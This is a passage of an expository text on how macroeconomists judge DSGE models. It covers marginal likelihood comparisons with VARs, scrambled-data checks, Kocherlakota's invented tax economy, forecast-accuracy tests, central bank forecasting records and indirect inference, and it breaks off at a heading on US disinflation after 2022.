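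No prior is neutral. Suppose an economist knows nothing about how often firms change their prices and treats every share of firms keeping their prices unchanged in a given quarter, from none to all, as equally likely. This implies a 50 percent chance that prices last less than two quarters on average. If the economist instead treats every average duration from one to ten quarters as equally likely, that chance is 11 percent.

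### The Smets–Wouters model against VARs

*Shocks and Frictions in US Business Cycles* (Smets and Wouters, 2007) helped make the marginal likelihood central to macroeconomics. It estimated 36 parameters of a DSGE model from seven American series for 1966 to 2004. A VAR with four lags of the same series has 196 lag coefficients. To make the models comparable, the paper used data from 1956 to 1965 to standardise the priors. The table shows the log marginal likelihoods, where higher is better. The last column uses a prior by Sims and Tao Zha that pulls the VAR's coefficients towards simple patterns, such as each series staying near its last value.

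| Lags in the VAR | VAR without a further prior | VAR with the Sims–Zha prior |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | −928.0 | −940.9 |
| 2 | −966.6 | −915.8 |
| 3 | −1,018.1 | −908.7 |
| 4 | −1,131.2 | −906.6 |
| 5 | not reported | −907.7 |
| DSGE model, for comparison | −905.8 | −905.8 |

The DSGE model beats the best VAR estimated without the prior by 22 log points, or odds of about 4 billion to 1. Earlier DSGE models had usually lost such comparisons badly. Against the best VAR estimated with the prior, the DSGE model leads by 0.8 log points, or odds of about 2 to 1.

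The DSGE model's small lead over the four-lag VAR depends on one setting in the VAR's prior. In a footnote, Smets and Wouters report that strengthening the prior on each series' own persistence raises the VAR's log marginal likelihood to −896, which puts the odds at about 18,000 to 1 against the DSGE model. The results support their claim that a model built on economic theory can compete with good statistical models, but they do not show which fits better.

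Smets and Wouters also used the marginal likelihood to find out which parts of their model mattered. They weakened one feature at a time until it was almost absent, then re-estimated everything else. These estimates left out the 1956–65 data, so the full model's score was −923 instead of −905.8.

| Feature nearly removed | Change in log marginal likelihood |
|---|---|
| Costs of changing investment quickly | −161 |
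| Sticky prices | −52 |
| Sticky wages | −50 |
| Habits in consumption | −36 |
| Fixed costs of production | −26 |
| Automatic adjustment of wages to past inflation | −4 |
| Variable use of machinery | −1 |
| Automatic adjustment of prices to past inflation | +5 |

These results seem to settle the dispute with RBC economists, because a model in which 90 percent of firms reprice each quarter fits about 52 log points worse. The other parameters also changed to compensate for the nearly flexible prices. The estimated degree to which prices follow past inflation rose from 0.22 to 0.84, and the shocks to prices became larger and more persistent.

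But Smets and Wouters kept their priors on the shocks the same. A model with flexible prices may need more persistent shocks to explain why inflation moves slowly, and it loses marginal likelihood if the prior treats such shocks as unlikely. To address this problem, Marco Del Negro and Frank Schorfheide's 2008 article on forming priors for DSGE models derived the priors for the shocks from beliefs about observable features of the economy, such as how volatile inflation is, so that each version of the model started with a reasonable chance of matching those features. They concluded that standard macroeconomic series could not distinguish theories that give sticky prices and wages a large role from those that give them a small one.

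Commenting on the working paper, Narayana Kocherlakota pointed out a weakness in their method. Economists usually base their beliefs about how volatile inflation is on the same data they then use for estimation. They could avoid this by using records of individual prices, but those records give more direct evidence of how often prices change than of how shocks behave.

### Data in the wrong order

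In *Empirical Macroeconomics and DSGE Modeling in Statistical Perspective*, the statisticians Daniel McDonald and Cosma Shalizi tested the Smets–Wouters model with two checks that they thought any statistical model should pass. They began by re-estimating its 36 parameters from the first 200 quarters of a data set that runs from 1956 to 2018.

For the first check, they treated these estimates as the truth and generated artificial data from the model. They estimated the parameters from the first 100 quarters of artificial data, then from 120, and so on up to 1,100 quarters, or 275 years. Each time, they forecast the next 1,000 quarters. They repeated the whole exercise 100 times, and even started each computer search at the true parameter values.

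The forecasts improved until the sample reached about 400 quarters, then levelled off with errors slightly larger than those from the true parameters. Many parameters were estimated accurately, but others settled on wrong values or never settled. The estimated parameter for how labour supply responds to wages was consistently far too low. The data contained almost no information about how closely wages follow past inflation, a parameter Smets and Wouters had estimated at 0.59.

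McDonald and Shalizi also calculated the best average score per quarter that any parameter values could achieve in the long run. Their fitted values scored above that limit for thousands of simulated years, so they inferred that reliable estimates would need samples that long.

That inference is doubtful. Fitting 36 parameters normally raises the log likelihood about 18 points above its value at the true parameters, which is 0.02 per quarter over 1,000 quarters and almost nothing over 10,000. Komunjer and Ng's results also imply that the remaining parameters are identified once the modeller fixes the five that Smets and Wouters fixed, so the estimates should converge on the true values as the sample grows. Some parameters are probably only weakly identified, but estimates that stay wrong after centuries of data could also come from a search that got stuck. McDonald and Shalizi themselves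 described the likelihood as having many flat stretches and local peaks. The check therefore shows that a careful attempt to estimate this model can fail, but not that every method would.

For the second check, they mislabelled the model's data, treating hours worked as inflation, investment as hours worked, and so on, in all 5,039 possible wrong orders of the seven series. They estimated the model for each order on the first 200 quarters and forecast the remaining 51. An unrestricted VAR forecasts equally well in any order, because it treats all the series alike. In a DSGE model the order matters only because of theoretical restrictions, such as households disliking work and investment adding to capital. If those restrictions describe the economy, scrambling the series should make the forecasts worse.

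| Measure of fit | Wrong orders that beat the correct one |
|---|---|
| Squared forecast errors, relative to those of the correct order | 38% |
| Squared forecast errors, relative to the variance of each series | 51% |
| Likelihood of the 51 later quarters | 8% |
| Likelihood of the first 200 quarters, with a penalty from the prior | 0% |

On the second measure, the best wrong order of the data series had an average error of 0.53, against 1.39 for the correct order. The wrong order with the best likelihood in the later quarters kept hours worked, the interest rate and investment in place. It put wages in place of output, output in place of inflation, inflation in place of consumption, and consumption in place of wages. McDonald and Shalizi rewrote Smets and Wouters's description of their model to match this order, so that households consume inflation.

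The top and bottom rows differ for several reasons. The likelihood takes into account how confident each forecast was and how the series move together, while squared errors ignore both. The 51 later quarters, from 2006 to 2018, contain one financial crisis and one slow recovery. With the series in the correct order, the model missed the depth of the recession and, even ten years later, predicted a much stronger recovery than happened. Any order that happened to give lower forecasts of output and investment would have done better in those years. The results do not show how the orders would rank over a calmer period.

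The zero in the last row is strong evidence that the model's fit depends on which series is which, although the prior helps, because Smets and Wouters wrote it with the correct order in mind. McDonald and Shalizi played this down by noting that 19 percent of the wrong orders scored within 10 percent of the correct one. But the correct order's score is a log likelihood of about −1,145, so a 10 percent gap is about 115 log points, which, read as odds, is about 10⁵⁰ to 1.

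The two checks still seriously weaken the case for the model. A model whose theory was a good guide to the economy should not do worse than half of its own scrambled versions, even in an unusual decade. Some of the estimated parameters, including ones meant to describe tastes and technology, also hardly changed when the series were reordered. An estimate that stays the same when inflation replaces consumption probably reflects the prior more than the data. McDonald and Shalizi reported very similar results for Kydland and Prescott's 1982 model. They did not claim that all DSGE models would fail, and they acknowledged that the alternatives might have the same flaws.

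### A perfect fit and a wrong answer

A model could pass every check of fit and still give bad policy advice. In *Frontiers in Monetary Policy Research* (Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis, 2007), Kocherlakota showed this with an invented economy. People there work more when taxes take less of their pay and work less when their taste for leisure increases, which is also when the government tends to raise taxes. The economy switches at random between two states, which everyone can observe, and the average tax rate, productivity and taste for leisure may differ between them. An economist with unlimited data wants to know how much a tax cut would raise output.

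Suppose that output actually rises by 5 percent if workers keep 10 percent more of their pay. The economist has two models:

- Model 1 has shocks to tastes, taxes and productivity, and assumes that the first two are unrelated. The economist estimates the effect of taxes from the ups and downs within each state.
- Model 2 assumes that tastes never change and that nothing varies within a state. The economist estimates the effect of taxes by comparing the averages of the two states.

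Model 1 matches every moment of the data exactly. Model 2 implies that hours never vary within a state, so its likelihood given the data is zero. Maximum likelihood, Bayesian odds and matching moments all select model 1.

But model 1 gives the wrong answer. When people want more leisure, hours fall and taxes rise, and in model 1 taxes account for all of the fall. If the taste shocks and the independent tax shocks are equally large, and taxes respond one for one to tastes, model 1 predicts that output will rise by 7.5 percent, when the correct figure is 5 percent.

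Model 2's prediction depends on how tastes differ between the states. Suppose workers keep 8 percent more of their pay in one state. If tastes are the same in both, hours are 4 percent higher there, and model 2 correctly predicts 5 percent. If people in that state also want enough extra leisure to cut hours by 1 percent, model 2 predicts 3.75 percent, which is still better than model 1's prediction. If the extra leisure cuts hours by 4 percent, model 2 predicts no effect. The data don't show which case is the actual one.

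Kocherlakota then considered a third model, which makes no assumption about how taxes and tastes are related. For any strength of the tax effect, the model's other 11 parameters can be set to reproduce the data exactly, so the data alone cannot determine how strong the effect is. If studies of households suggest that the effect lies between 2 and 8 percent, the economist can report only that range. Kocherlakota saw this as an argument for calibration, because the useful information comes from outside the macroeconomic data.

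The example was aimed at the model of the euro area that Smets and Wouters published in 2003, which had ten shocks. They assumed that the shocks were unrelated and that four of them did not persist, and said they did so to identify the parameters. Kocherlakota objected that an assumption made for convenience is not evidence, and that adding shocks to improve a model's fit should not increase anyone's confidence in its policy predictions.

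Lee Ohanian, commenting on the paper in the same issue, gave historical reasons to doubt that shocks are unrelated. Military spending in the Second World War led to scientific breakthroughs that raised productivity, and the government financed part of that spending by creating money. The Great Depression led to a wave of regulation. But Ohanian thought the proposed remedy would be hard to apply to a model with dozens of parameters, because economists would have to specify many joint priors over all of them and then interpret all the results.

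Ohanian also argued that central banks relied too much on models with a Phillips curve. The curve would suggest a positive correlation between output growth and inflation, but in American data from 1957 to 2006 the correlation was −0.23. Yet from 1996 to 2006, the Federal Reserve's interest rate and unemployment moved in opposite directions, with a correlation of −0.91. Kocherlakota's problem also applies to Ohanian's evidence, because supply shocks and good monetary policy can hide an intact Phillips curve.

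Kocherlakota also made a stronger claim, that economists should expect models that fit better to give worse answers, because a better fit usually requires extra shocks about which they know little. The example does not support this. Model 2 sets shocks to tastes to zero, which is also an assumption about something nobody observes. In the example, economists cannot tell from fit which model gives the better answer.

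### Putting the theory inside a larger model

David Hendry, an econometrician at Oxford, has long argued that economists should begin with a model general enough to describe the data and then simplify it. In 2015 Hendry and Søren Johansen set out a version that protects the economist's theory during the search. Suppose that a theory explains consumption growth by income growth and the interest rate, and that there are 160 quarters of data. The economist proceeds as follows:

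1. Collect other variables that might matter, such as house prices, credit and past values of everything. Suppose there are 40.
2. Add an indicator for each quarter, which equals one in that quarter and zero in all others. This makes 200 candidates. An indicator picks up an event that the theory cannot explain, and a run of them suggests that the relationship has shifted.
3. Remove from each candidate the part that income growth and the interest rate already explain.
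4. Always keep the theory's variables, and keep a candidate only if it is significant at the 0.5 percent level. A computer does this in blocks, because there are more candidates than quarters.

If the theory is correct and complete, about one of the 200 candidates will survive by chance, and the theory's estimated coefficients will be almost the same as if the economist had fitted the theory alone. If the theory is incomplete, the survivors show what it left out. The economist therefore loses little by searching. Keynes had complained that Tinbergen's method needed a complete list of causes in advance, whereas Hendry's needs a list that includes the ones that matter.

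The method also allows a test of the Lucas critique. The economist finds the quarters in which the central bank's behaviour shifted and adds indicators for those quarters to the consumption equation. If the indicators are insignificant, the equation held steady when policy changed. This is more direct evidence than deriving the equation from optimising behaviour, but it covers only past policy changes.

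Hendry's approach works best for equations in observed variables. Expectations need proxies, and a list of measured candidates might not have included the taste for leisure in Kocherlakota's economy. Keeping variables because they are statistically significant also tends to exaggerate their estimated effects, so the economist has to correct for that.

DSGE modellers can nest a theory in a VAR, a method that *How Good Is What You've Got?* (Del Negro and Schorfheide, 2006) presents as a toolkit for evaluating DSGE models. The economist simulates artificial data from a DSGE model, adds them to the actual data and estimates a VAR on the combined sample. If there are 120 actual quarters and 240 artificial ones, the theory has a weight of 2. A very large weight makes the VAR satisfy the theory's restrictions almost exactly, while a small one leaves it almost unrestricted. The economist tries many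 weights and uses the marginal likelihood to choose among them.

The chosen weight measures how far the theory can be trusted, without assuming that it is true. Comparing the impulse responses before and after relaxing the theory's restrictions also shows where it fails. Del Negro, Schorfheide, Smets and Wouters found that the errors of a large New Keynesian model were no longer large enough to rule it out for everyday policy analysis, but were "not small enough to be ignored". The improved VAR usually forecasts better than the theory alone, but economists cannot safely use it to predict the effects of a policy that has never been tried, because they do not know how the corrections to the theory would change under that policy.

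### Keeping a model that the data reject

In 2024, Xiaohong Chen, Lars Peter Hansen and Peter Hansen published a method that starts from a model the data have clearly rejected. They keep the model's equations but drop rational expectations, so people's beliefs may differ from the actual probabilities. They limit how wrong the beliefs may be with statistical distances, such as the Kullback–Leibler distance.

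Suppose a model of saving makes sense only if people expect shares to return 2 percent a year, while actual returns have averaged 6 percent with a standard deviation of 16 points. Under rational expectations the model is false. If returns follow a bell curve, the beliefs it requires lie at a Kullback–Leibler distance of about 0.03 per year from the actual distribution. After a century of returns, the odds against these beliefs would typically be about 23 to 1, so an investor could easily hold them for a few decades without noticing the mistake. If the required distance had been 0.5 per year, the same odds would have built up in about six years, and it would be much less plausible to blame the model's failure on mistaken beliefs.

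The economist then sets a limit on the distance and reports the range of answers that beliefs within it allow, instead of a single estimate with a misleadingly small margin of error. The limit is a matter of judgement, and the method assumes that beliefs explain the whole failure, though the saving equation itself may be wrong. Surveys of the returns investors expect can help check this.

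## What forecasting records show, and how little they can settle

Economists who rank models by likelihood usually use data they had already seen when they built the models. Forecasting contests avoid this problem, at least in principle. *Assessing Applied Econometric Results* (1993) took the strict view that economists can test a model only on data that did not exist when they formulated it. It concluded from such tests that econometric models approximate a changing reality.

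### Scoring forecasts

In an out-of-sample test, the economist estimates a model on data up to, say, the end of 1991, forecasts the next few quarters and compares the forecasts with what happened. The economist then adds a quarter of data, estimates the model again and makes new forecasts. The usual score is the root mean squared error (RMSE):

RMSE = √[(1/T) × Σ(xₜ − x̂ₜ)²]

Here x̂ₜ is the forecast of x for quarter t, and T is the number of forecasts. If the errors in four quarters are 1, −1, 2 and 0 percentage points, the squared errors average 1.5 and the RMSE is 1.22. Economists compare this RMSE with that of a VAR or a naive rule, such as the random walk forecast that inflation will stay at its current rate.

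A fair test uses real-time data, the figures available when the forecast was made, before later revisions. The economist also has to choose which version of the outcome to compare forecasts with. Sims (2002), in *The Role of Models and Probabilities in the Monetary Policy Process*, scored Federal Reserve forecasts against the latest revisions, partly to avoid penalizing a forecaster for missing a recession that later revisions removed. Christina and David Romer had used figures published soon after the event, and the results were similar.

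The model with the lower RMSE may just have been lucky. In 1995, Francis Diebold and Roberto Mariano proposed what became the standard test for this. For each quarter, the economist subtracts one model's squared error from the other's. If the models are equally accurate, this loss difference averages zero in the long run. The test statistic is

t = d̄ / (s / √n)

where d̄ is the average loss difference, s is its standard deviation and n is the number of independent forecasts. If the models were equally accurate, chance would push t beyond 1.96 in either direction only 5 percent of the time.

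Suppose that model A's squared errors average 1.0 and model B's average 1.1, so that A's RMSE is about 5 percent lower. The quarterly differences in squared error average 0.1 and have a standard deviation of 0.8. After 40 independent quarterly forecasts, the t-statistic is 0.1 / (0.8 / √40), or 0.79, so the difference is not statistically significant at the 5 percent level. Reaching 1.96 would take (1.96 × 0.8 / 0.1)² forecasts, which is about 246 quarters, or 61 years. If model A's advantage were twice as large and the standard deviation were the same, about 15 years would be enough.

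Forecasts for a year ahead take even longer to judge. If they are made every quarter, their errors overlap, because each forecast period shares three of its four quarters, and the surprises in them, with the next. Suppose the loss differences have a correlation of 0.75 between neighbouring quarters, 0.5 at two quarters apart and 0.25 at three. Forty forecasts then contain about as much information as ten independent ones, and judging them takes 246 years instead of 61.

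### Large models against naive rules

Christ (1951), in *A Test of an Econometric Model for the United States, 1921-1947*, wrote that the ultimate test of an econometric model is to check its predictions. Andrew Marshall had already tested a sixteen-equation model by Lawrence Klein on data for 1946 and 1947 and rejected several of its equations. Christ revised the model, re-estimated it with those two years included and forecast 1948. He compared its forecasts with those of two naive rules, one forecasting that each variable would stay at its 1947 level and the other that it would change by as much as it had the year before. Overall, the model did no better than the rules.

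One year is very little evidence, and 1948 followed a war that had disrupted most of the relationships in the model. The result was still embarrassing, because the rules contained no economics. Christ also warned that economists usually choose a model after looking at the data they will use to estimate it, which makes the estimates look more precise than they are.

The models of the 1960s were larger and used more data. Nelson (1972), in *The Prediction Performance of the FRB-MIT-PENN Model of the U.S. Economy*, tested the model that the Federal Reserve had developed with academics at MIT and the University of Pennsylvania. He compared it with single equations that forecast each series only from its own past values and past forecast errors. The large model fitted most series better over the period used for estimation, but the single equations forecast most of them better afterwards.

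Cooper (1972), in *The Predictive Performance of Quarterly Econometric Models of the United States*, found that none of the models he tested was generally superior to a mechanical forecasting scheme, and that none clearly beat the others. Defenders replied that Cooper had re-estimated all the models with one uniform procedure and left out the adjustments that their builders made in practice. This is a fair objection to the ranking, but it also implies that some of the models' accuracy came from the judgement of the people running them. Given these results, Lucas was generous in 1976 to accept that the big models forecast well over short horizons.

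### The Federal Reserve's forecasts

Sims compared the judgemental forecasts in the Green Book, which Federal Reserve staff prepare for the Fed's policy meetings, with forecasts from a later version of the model Nelson had tested. The table gives the RMSEs, in percentage points, of four-quarter-ahead forecasts made between 1979 and 1995.

| Forecast | Inflation | Output growth |
|---|---|---|
| Naive (no change) | 1.35 | 4.58 |
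| Survey of professional forecasters | 1.54 | 3.12 |
| Federal Reserve model | 1.24 | 3.24 |
| Federal Reserve staff | 1.16 | 3.02 |

The staff did best on both variables. Sims had 68 quarters of data, and he calculated how many it would take, if the same pattern continued, for each lead to become statistically significant. On inflation, the staff's lead over the survey would need only 12 quarters, so the evidence for it is strong, but their lead over the model would need 243.

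It is hard to separate the staff's record from the model's, partly because they tended to make the same mistakes. Their inflation forecasts had a correlation of 0.95 with each other, but the staff's had a correlation of only 0.89 with actual inflation. The staff also ran their judgemental forecasts through the model and used each to revise the other, so the two records are not independent.

The staff's advantage also doesn't show that they understood the economy better. The forecasters Sims interviewed thought it came almost entirely from knowing more about the current quarter and the next one, because they followed many detailed statistics that a quarterly model leaves out. When Sims added the staff's inflation forecasts to a VAR, the odds were 5 to 2 in favor of including them. When the VAR also contained the next quarter's actual interest rate, the odds were about 10 to 1 against including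 them. Part of the staff's advantage may therefore have come from knowing what their own institution was about to do.

The choice of period can also reverse a ranking. In 2001, Andrew Atkeson and Lee Ohanian reported that the Green Book's inflation forecasts from 1984 to 1999 were no better than a naive rule that next year's inflation will equal last year's average. Sims found that the rule nearly matched the Green Book from 1984 to 1995, but was much worse than any other forecast when the sample began in 1979. Inflation rose and fell quickly around 1980, so a rule based on last year's average was often badly out of date. Inflation moved little after 1984, which left other forecasts little room to improve on the rule.

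### DSGE models from 1992 to 2007

In *How Useful Are Estimated DSGE Model Forecasts for Central Bankers*, Edge and Gürkaynak (2010) tested the Smets–Wouters model in real time. They estimated it more than 300 times, using only the data available on each forecast date from 1992. The model's forecasts of inflation and output growth had a lower root mean squared error than those of the Green Book and a Bayesian VAR, except for inflation at very short horizons. In earlier studies, economists had taken such results as a vindication of DSGE models.

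Edge and Gürkaynak then regressed actual values on the forecasts to see how closely the two were related. This method gives a forecaster credit even for predictions that are consistently too high. The table shows the share of the variation in actual values that each forecast accounted for four quarters ahead, counting the current quarter as the first.

| Forecast | Inflation | Output growth | Change in interest rate |
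|---|---|---|---|
| Smets–Wouters model | 2% | 8% | 17% |
| Bayesian VAR | 4% | 1% | 16% |
| Federal Reserve staff | 2% | 0% | 3% |

A constant forecast equal to the average over the period did about as well as any of these for inflation and growth. Sims, commenting on the paper, objected to calling the forecasts poor. Nobody could have made the constant forecast in 1992, because it required knowing the average for the next fourteen years. The Smets–Wouters model significantly beat the random walk and the VAR, which were available then.

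Edge and Gürkaynak also thought the model's error band for inflation six quarters ahead, at 3.6 points, was too wide to be much use to policymakers. Sims replied that policymakers should know how uncertain the future is. Sweden's central bank was publishing a band of about 4.8 points. Sims is right that the model was the best method available, but if the best method predicts almost nothing, its ranking is little evidence of how well it describes the economy.

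Edge and Gürkaynak extended the test to 2010 with private forecasts in place of the Green Book. Every method's year-ahead forecasts missed the recession and then its severity. The private forecasters corrected their forecasts faster as each quarter approached, because they saw monthly data and knew that interest rates could not fall far below zero. The Smets–Wouters model and the VAR both forecast deeply negative rates.

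Gürkaynak, Kısacıkoğlu and Rossi (2013), in *Do DSGE Models Forecast More Accurately Out-of-Sample than VAR Models*, tested the Smets–Wouters model against more competitors over 1992 to 2007 and found no single best method. For output growth, an equation using only past growth was usually most accurate one quarter ahead, and the DSGE model was most accurate two years ahead. For inflation, the ranking was reversed. A three-variable VAR forecast better than the seven-variable Bayesian VAR that had been the standard benchmark, so beating the larger VAR had been only weak evidence of a DSGE model's forecasting ability.

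Gürkaynak and colleagues also ran the Diebold–Mariano test on a moving window of about seven years and found that the rankings changed over time. The simple equation forecast output growth better than the DSGE model at short horizons in the 1990s but later lost its lead. The DSGE model's inflation forecasts became worse relative to those of its competitors. Gürkaynak and colleagues suggested that this decline was partly because the model's builders had chosen its features to fit data up to about 2004, so only later quarters were a true test. Ricardo Reis had made the same criticism of Edge and Gürkaynak's paper. Using real-time data keeps later figures out of the estimates, but the Smets–Wouters equations themselves came from two decades of adjusting theory to the data.

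### After 2021

In December 2021, European Central Bank staff projected that euro area inflation would average 3.2 percent in 2022, but it averaged 8.4 percent. Ben Bernanke, a former chairman of the Federal Reserve, reviewed the Bank of England's forecasting at the bank's request in 2024. He found that its recent errors were large but comparable with those of other central banks and private forecasters. He recommended that the bank publish alternative scenarios and stop publishing its fan charts, which show the range of likely outcomes.

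Such errors are partly excusable, because the forecasters did not know that Russia would invade Ukraine and energy prices would soar. The ECB could check this excuse, because its projections start from explicit assumptions about energy prices, interest rates and exchange rates. ECB staff reran the models with the actual values of these variables, and the models still underestimated the surge in inflation (Ciccarelli and Kornprobst, 2026, *Still fit for purpose*).

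Ciccarelli and Kornprobst blame the models' linear equations, which assume that doubling a shock doubles its effect. In a linear version, a 10 percent rise in energy and food prices raises other consumer prices by 0.09 percent. In a version where the effect depends on the size of the shock and the state of the economy, it raises them by 0.12 to 0.22 percent. Firms passed on higher costs more readily than in the past, and wages caught up unusually fast. ECB staff had estimated the models mostly on data from years of low inflation. The ECB has since re-estimated its main models on longer samples, separated fuel, gas and electricity prices, and added models in which firms change prices more often when inflation is high.

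This is stronger evidence against the old models than the raw forecast errors, because it removes most of the outside explanations. But Ciccarelli and Kornprobst work for the ECB, and they do not say how much of the error remained after the rerun. The new equations were also written after the event, and in Lakatos's terms they will count as progress if they predict something new, such as a weaker effect when energy prices jump from a calm starting point. The ECB used the approach in its March 2026 scenarios, when war in the Middle East threatened energy supplies. Showing whether the forecasts have improved will take more than a few quarters of data.

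### Good policy and unpredictable inflation

Edge and Gürkaynak argued that forecasting ability is "simply not a proper metric" for judging a model, because a central bank that does its job well makes inflation hard to forecast. If the bank sees inflation coming and raises its interest rate enough to stop it, the only changes in inflation left are those it did not foresee. They suggested that the Smets–Wouters model's poor forecasting record could even be evidence in its favour.

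Suppose inflation next year equals 2 percent, plus a pressure that a good model can detect in advance, plus a surprise. Both the pressure and the surprise have a standard deviation of 1 point. If the central bank does nothing, the correct model explains half of the variation in inflation. If the bank offsets 90 percent of the pressure, the model explains only 1 percent. The model's RMSE is then 1.000 points, compared with 1.005 for a constant forecast of 2 percent. The Diebold–Mariano test would need about 1,500 independent forecasts to detect the difference. Yet if the bank believed the constant forecast and stopped responding, the standard deviation of inflation would rise from 1.0 to 1.4 points.

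The argument is sound, but it can be used to defend a wrong model as well as a right one. Edge and Gürkaynak accept this, noting that a model in which inflation is a constant plus random noise also implies that nobody can forecast inflation. They also concede that the argument fits the simplest New Keynesian models better than the one they tested. In the Smets–Wouters model, sticky wages create a trade-off between stabilising inflation and stabilising output, so the best policy leaves some predictable movement in inflation. David Romer added that a predictable output gap makes inflation predictable even in the simplest models.

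Interest-rate forecasts offer some evidence on whether policy was responsible for the poor record. If the Federal Reserve was offsetting pressures that a model could detect, the model should have been able to forecast the Federal Reserve's actions. Sims noted that the Smets–Wouters model did forecast changes in interest rates fairly well. In his reading, it predicted stable inflation and growth because it captured how policy reacted and the effects of that reaction. But the VAR forecast interest rates almost equally well, so this evidence does not favour the model's account of why the policy worked.

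Reis was more sceptical, because the model's errors from 2008 to 2010 were large and persistent. If good policy had kept its errors small before then, policy must suddenly have become much less effective. That is possible, since the Federal Reserve's interest rate reached zero in December 2008 and could not fall much further. But the Smets–Wouters model contains no such limit, so anyone who defends it this way must admit that it left out something important.

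### Forecasting well for the wrong reasons

A model can also forecast well and still lead to bad advice. Suppose inflation, measured relative to its normal level, equals 0.2 times the output gap plus a shock, and both the gap and the shock shrink by a fifth each quarter. This quarter the gap is 2 percent and the shock is 1 point, so inflation is 1.4 points above normal. The correct forecast for next quarter is 0.2 × 1.6 + 0.8, or 1.12 points. An economist whose model assumes that the output gap has no effect on inflation will treat all 1.4 points as a shock, expect it to shrink by a fifth, and also forecast 1.12.

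The two forecasts will be identical in every quarter, so no forecasting contest can distinguish the models. But the models disagree about what would happen if the central bank closed the output gap by next quarter. Inflation would fall to 0.8 points above normal, while the false model predicts 1.12 points whether or not the gap closes. The false model forecasts well because its shock term absorbs the effect it leaves out.

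Minford, Xu and Zhou (2015), in *How good are out of sample forecasting tests on DSGE models*, measured how much this matters in a model of realistic size. They treated the Smets–Wouters model, with its published estimates, as the true economy and generated 1,000 artificial histories of 200 quarters each. They made false models by alternately raising and lowering the true parameters by a fixed percentage, and re-estimated how the shocks behaved in each one. They used the first 133 quarters of every history for the initial estimates and forecast the remaining 67, updating the estimates each quarter. They then compared each model's joint RMSE for output growth, inflation and the interest rate with that of a one-lag VAR.

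They rejected a model if its RMSE relative to the VAR was worse than 95 percent of those the true model produced. The table shows how often this happened, alongside the results of indirect inference, a different test that Minford had developed with three other co-authors.

| Error in the parameters | Forecasts four quarters ahead | Forecasts eight quarters ahead | Indirect inference |
|---|---|---|---|
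| None | 5% | 5% | 5% |
| 3% | 9% | 5% | 52% |
| 7% | 23% | 7% | 99% |
| 10% | 36% | 10% | 100% |
| 15% | 74% | 30% | 100% |
| 20% | 100% | 91% | 100% |

A forecasting test a year ahead fails to detect a model with 10 percent errors nearly two times in three. On average, the false models also forecast better than the VAR until their errors reached 7 percent at a one-year horizon and 15 percent at two years. Minford and colleagues attribute this to the shocks in a false model, which grow to absorb its mistakes, so that the model starts to behave partly like a VAR. The same effect may partly explain why some wrongly ordered versions of the Smets–Wouters model forecast better than the original.

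Minford and colleagues describe models with errors of 7 percent as badly misspecified. The errors apply to every parameter at once, so their effects can accumulate, even though each error is much smaller than the differences between economists' estimates of how often firms change their prices. The true model can also fail the test. When Minford and colleagues tested whether a model forecast significantly better than one that merely equalled the VAR, the true model passed only 17 percent of the time for forecasts a year ahead, so a central bank that demanded such proof would usually reject it.

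### Indirect inference

Indirect inference does not forecast anything. It compares the patterns in the actual data with the patterns that a model produces in simulations:

1. The economist fits a small VAR to the actual data. With output, inflation and the interest rate and one lag, it has nine lag coefficients, and the economist can add the variances of the three equations' errors. These twelve numbers summarise how the series behave.
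2. The economist works out which shocks the structural model needs to reproduce the data, and estimates how long each type of shock lasts.
3. A computer draws from these shocks at random and runs the model to produce, say, 1,000 artificial histories as long as the actual one.
4. The economist fits the same VAR to every artificial history. The 1,000 sets of twelve numbers show what the VAR could look like if the model were true.
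5. The economist measures how far the actual numbers lie from the simulated ones, using the Wald statistic W = (a − ā)′Ω⁻¹(a − ā). Here a is the actual set of numbers, ā is the average simulated set, and Ω is the covariance matrix of the simulated sets.
6. If W is larger than the values for 95 percent of the artificial histories, the economist rejects the model.

Suppose the economist used only one number, the effect of last quarter's inflation on this quarter's. If it is 0.8 in the data but averages 0.6 in the simulations, with a standard deviation of 0.08, W is (0.2 / 0.08)², or 6.25. The usual cutoff for one number is about 3.8, so the economist rejects the model. With several numbers, Ω also accounts for the tendency of some to move together.

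The test detects false models better because larger shocks do not hide a mistake as easily. For the model that ignores the output gap, the economist would simulate the gap and the shocks as unrelated. Inflation and the gap would then be uncorrelated in the simulations but would rise together in the actual data.

When Minford's group applied the test to the actual economy, it strongly rejected the Smets–Wouters model, whose year-ahead forecasts had an RMSE about 20 percent lower than those of a one-lag VAR. The group then found that a version in which some firms and workers operate in competitive markets passed for the calm decades before the financial crisis. Minford argued that a model that passes will forecast at least as well as a time series model and be "reliable for policy assessment".

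Minford and colleagues are advocates of their own method, and several features of the experiment favour it. The indirect inference test used all 200 quarters of each history, while the forecasting test used only the errors from the last 67. The experiment used a single true model, and every false model had the right equations with the wrong parameter values, whereas economists' models are usually false because they leave something out, such as banks. About half the time, the indirect inference test rejected parameters that were only 3 percent off, which recalls Lucas and Prescott's complaint about tests that reject too many good models. The result also depends on which series and how many lags the economist puts in the VAR.

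The claim about policy goes too far. In Kocherlakota's invented economy, the model that matched every moment of the data exactly would pass an indirect inference test, even though it overstated the effect of a tax cut. Indirect inference is a strong test of whether a model can generate data like those in the sample, but a central bank needs to know what would happen under a policy not in the sample.

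### Should a model that is right about causes forecast well?

A model can be right about causes but bad at forecasting, just as a doctor can be right that smoking causes lung cancer without being able to say which smokers will get it. In Minford and colleagues' experiment, the true model did forecast better than the VAR on average. But economists do not know the true parameters, and a correct model with imprecise estimates can forecast worse than a cruder one with fewer parameters to estimate. Many outcomes also depend on events outside the model.

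Reis thought macroeconomists were asking too much of their models. Nobody expects labour economists who study a school reform to forecast average test scores three years ahead. Reis used the Smets–Wouters model to estimate what would have happened if the Federal Reserve had not cut interest rates sharply after the attacks of September 11, 2001. Simulated inflation in the second quarter of 2003 was close to zero, compared with actual inflation of 0.3 percent for the quarter. Although nobody could have forecast the attacks, Reis argued that the model was still useful for choosing a response. But the poor forecasts gave Reis a "strong hint" that predictions of a policy's effects might not be trustworthy either.

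The ECB's exercise suggests a fairer standard. A model that is right about causes need not predict a war, but it should come close on inflation once economists enter the actual energy prices and interest rates. It will sometimes still fail because of another event they left out, so they have to check for those too.

Forecasts can also settle a dispute quickly if those of rival models differ by much more than their usual errors. Suppose two models forecast unemployment 3 points apart, each with a standard error of 1 point. If the outcome exactly matches one model's forecast, that single observation favours that model by 90 to 1. Such cases are rare because most models give similar forecasts in ordinary years, but in 2022 economists' forecasts of American unemployment were unusually far apart.

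## A near-decisive contest: American disinflation after 2022

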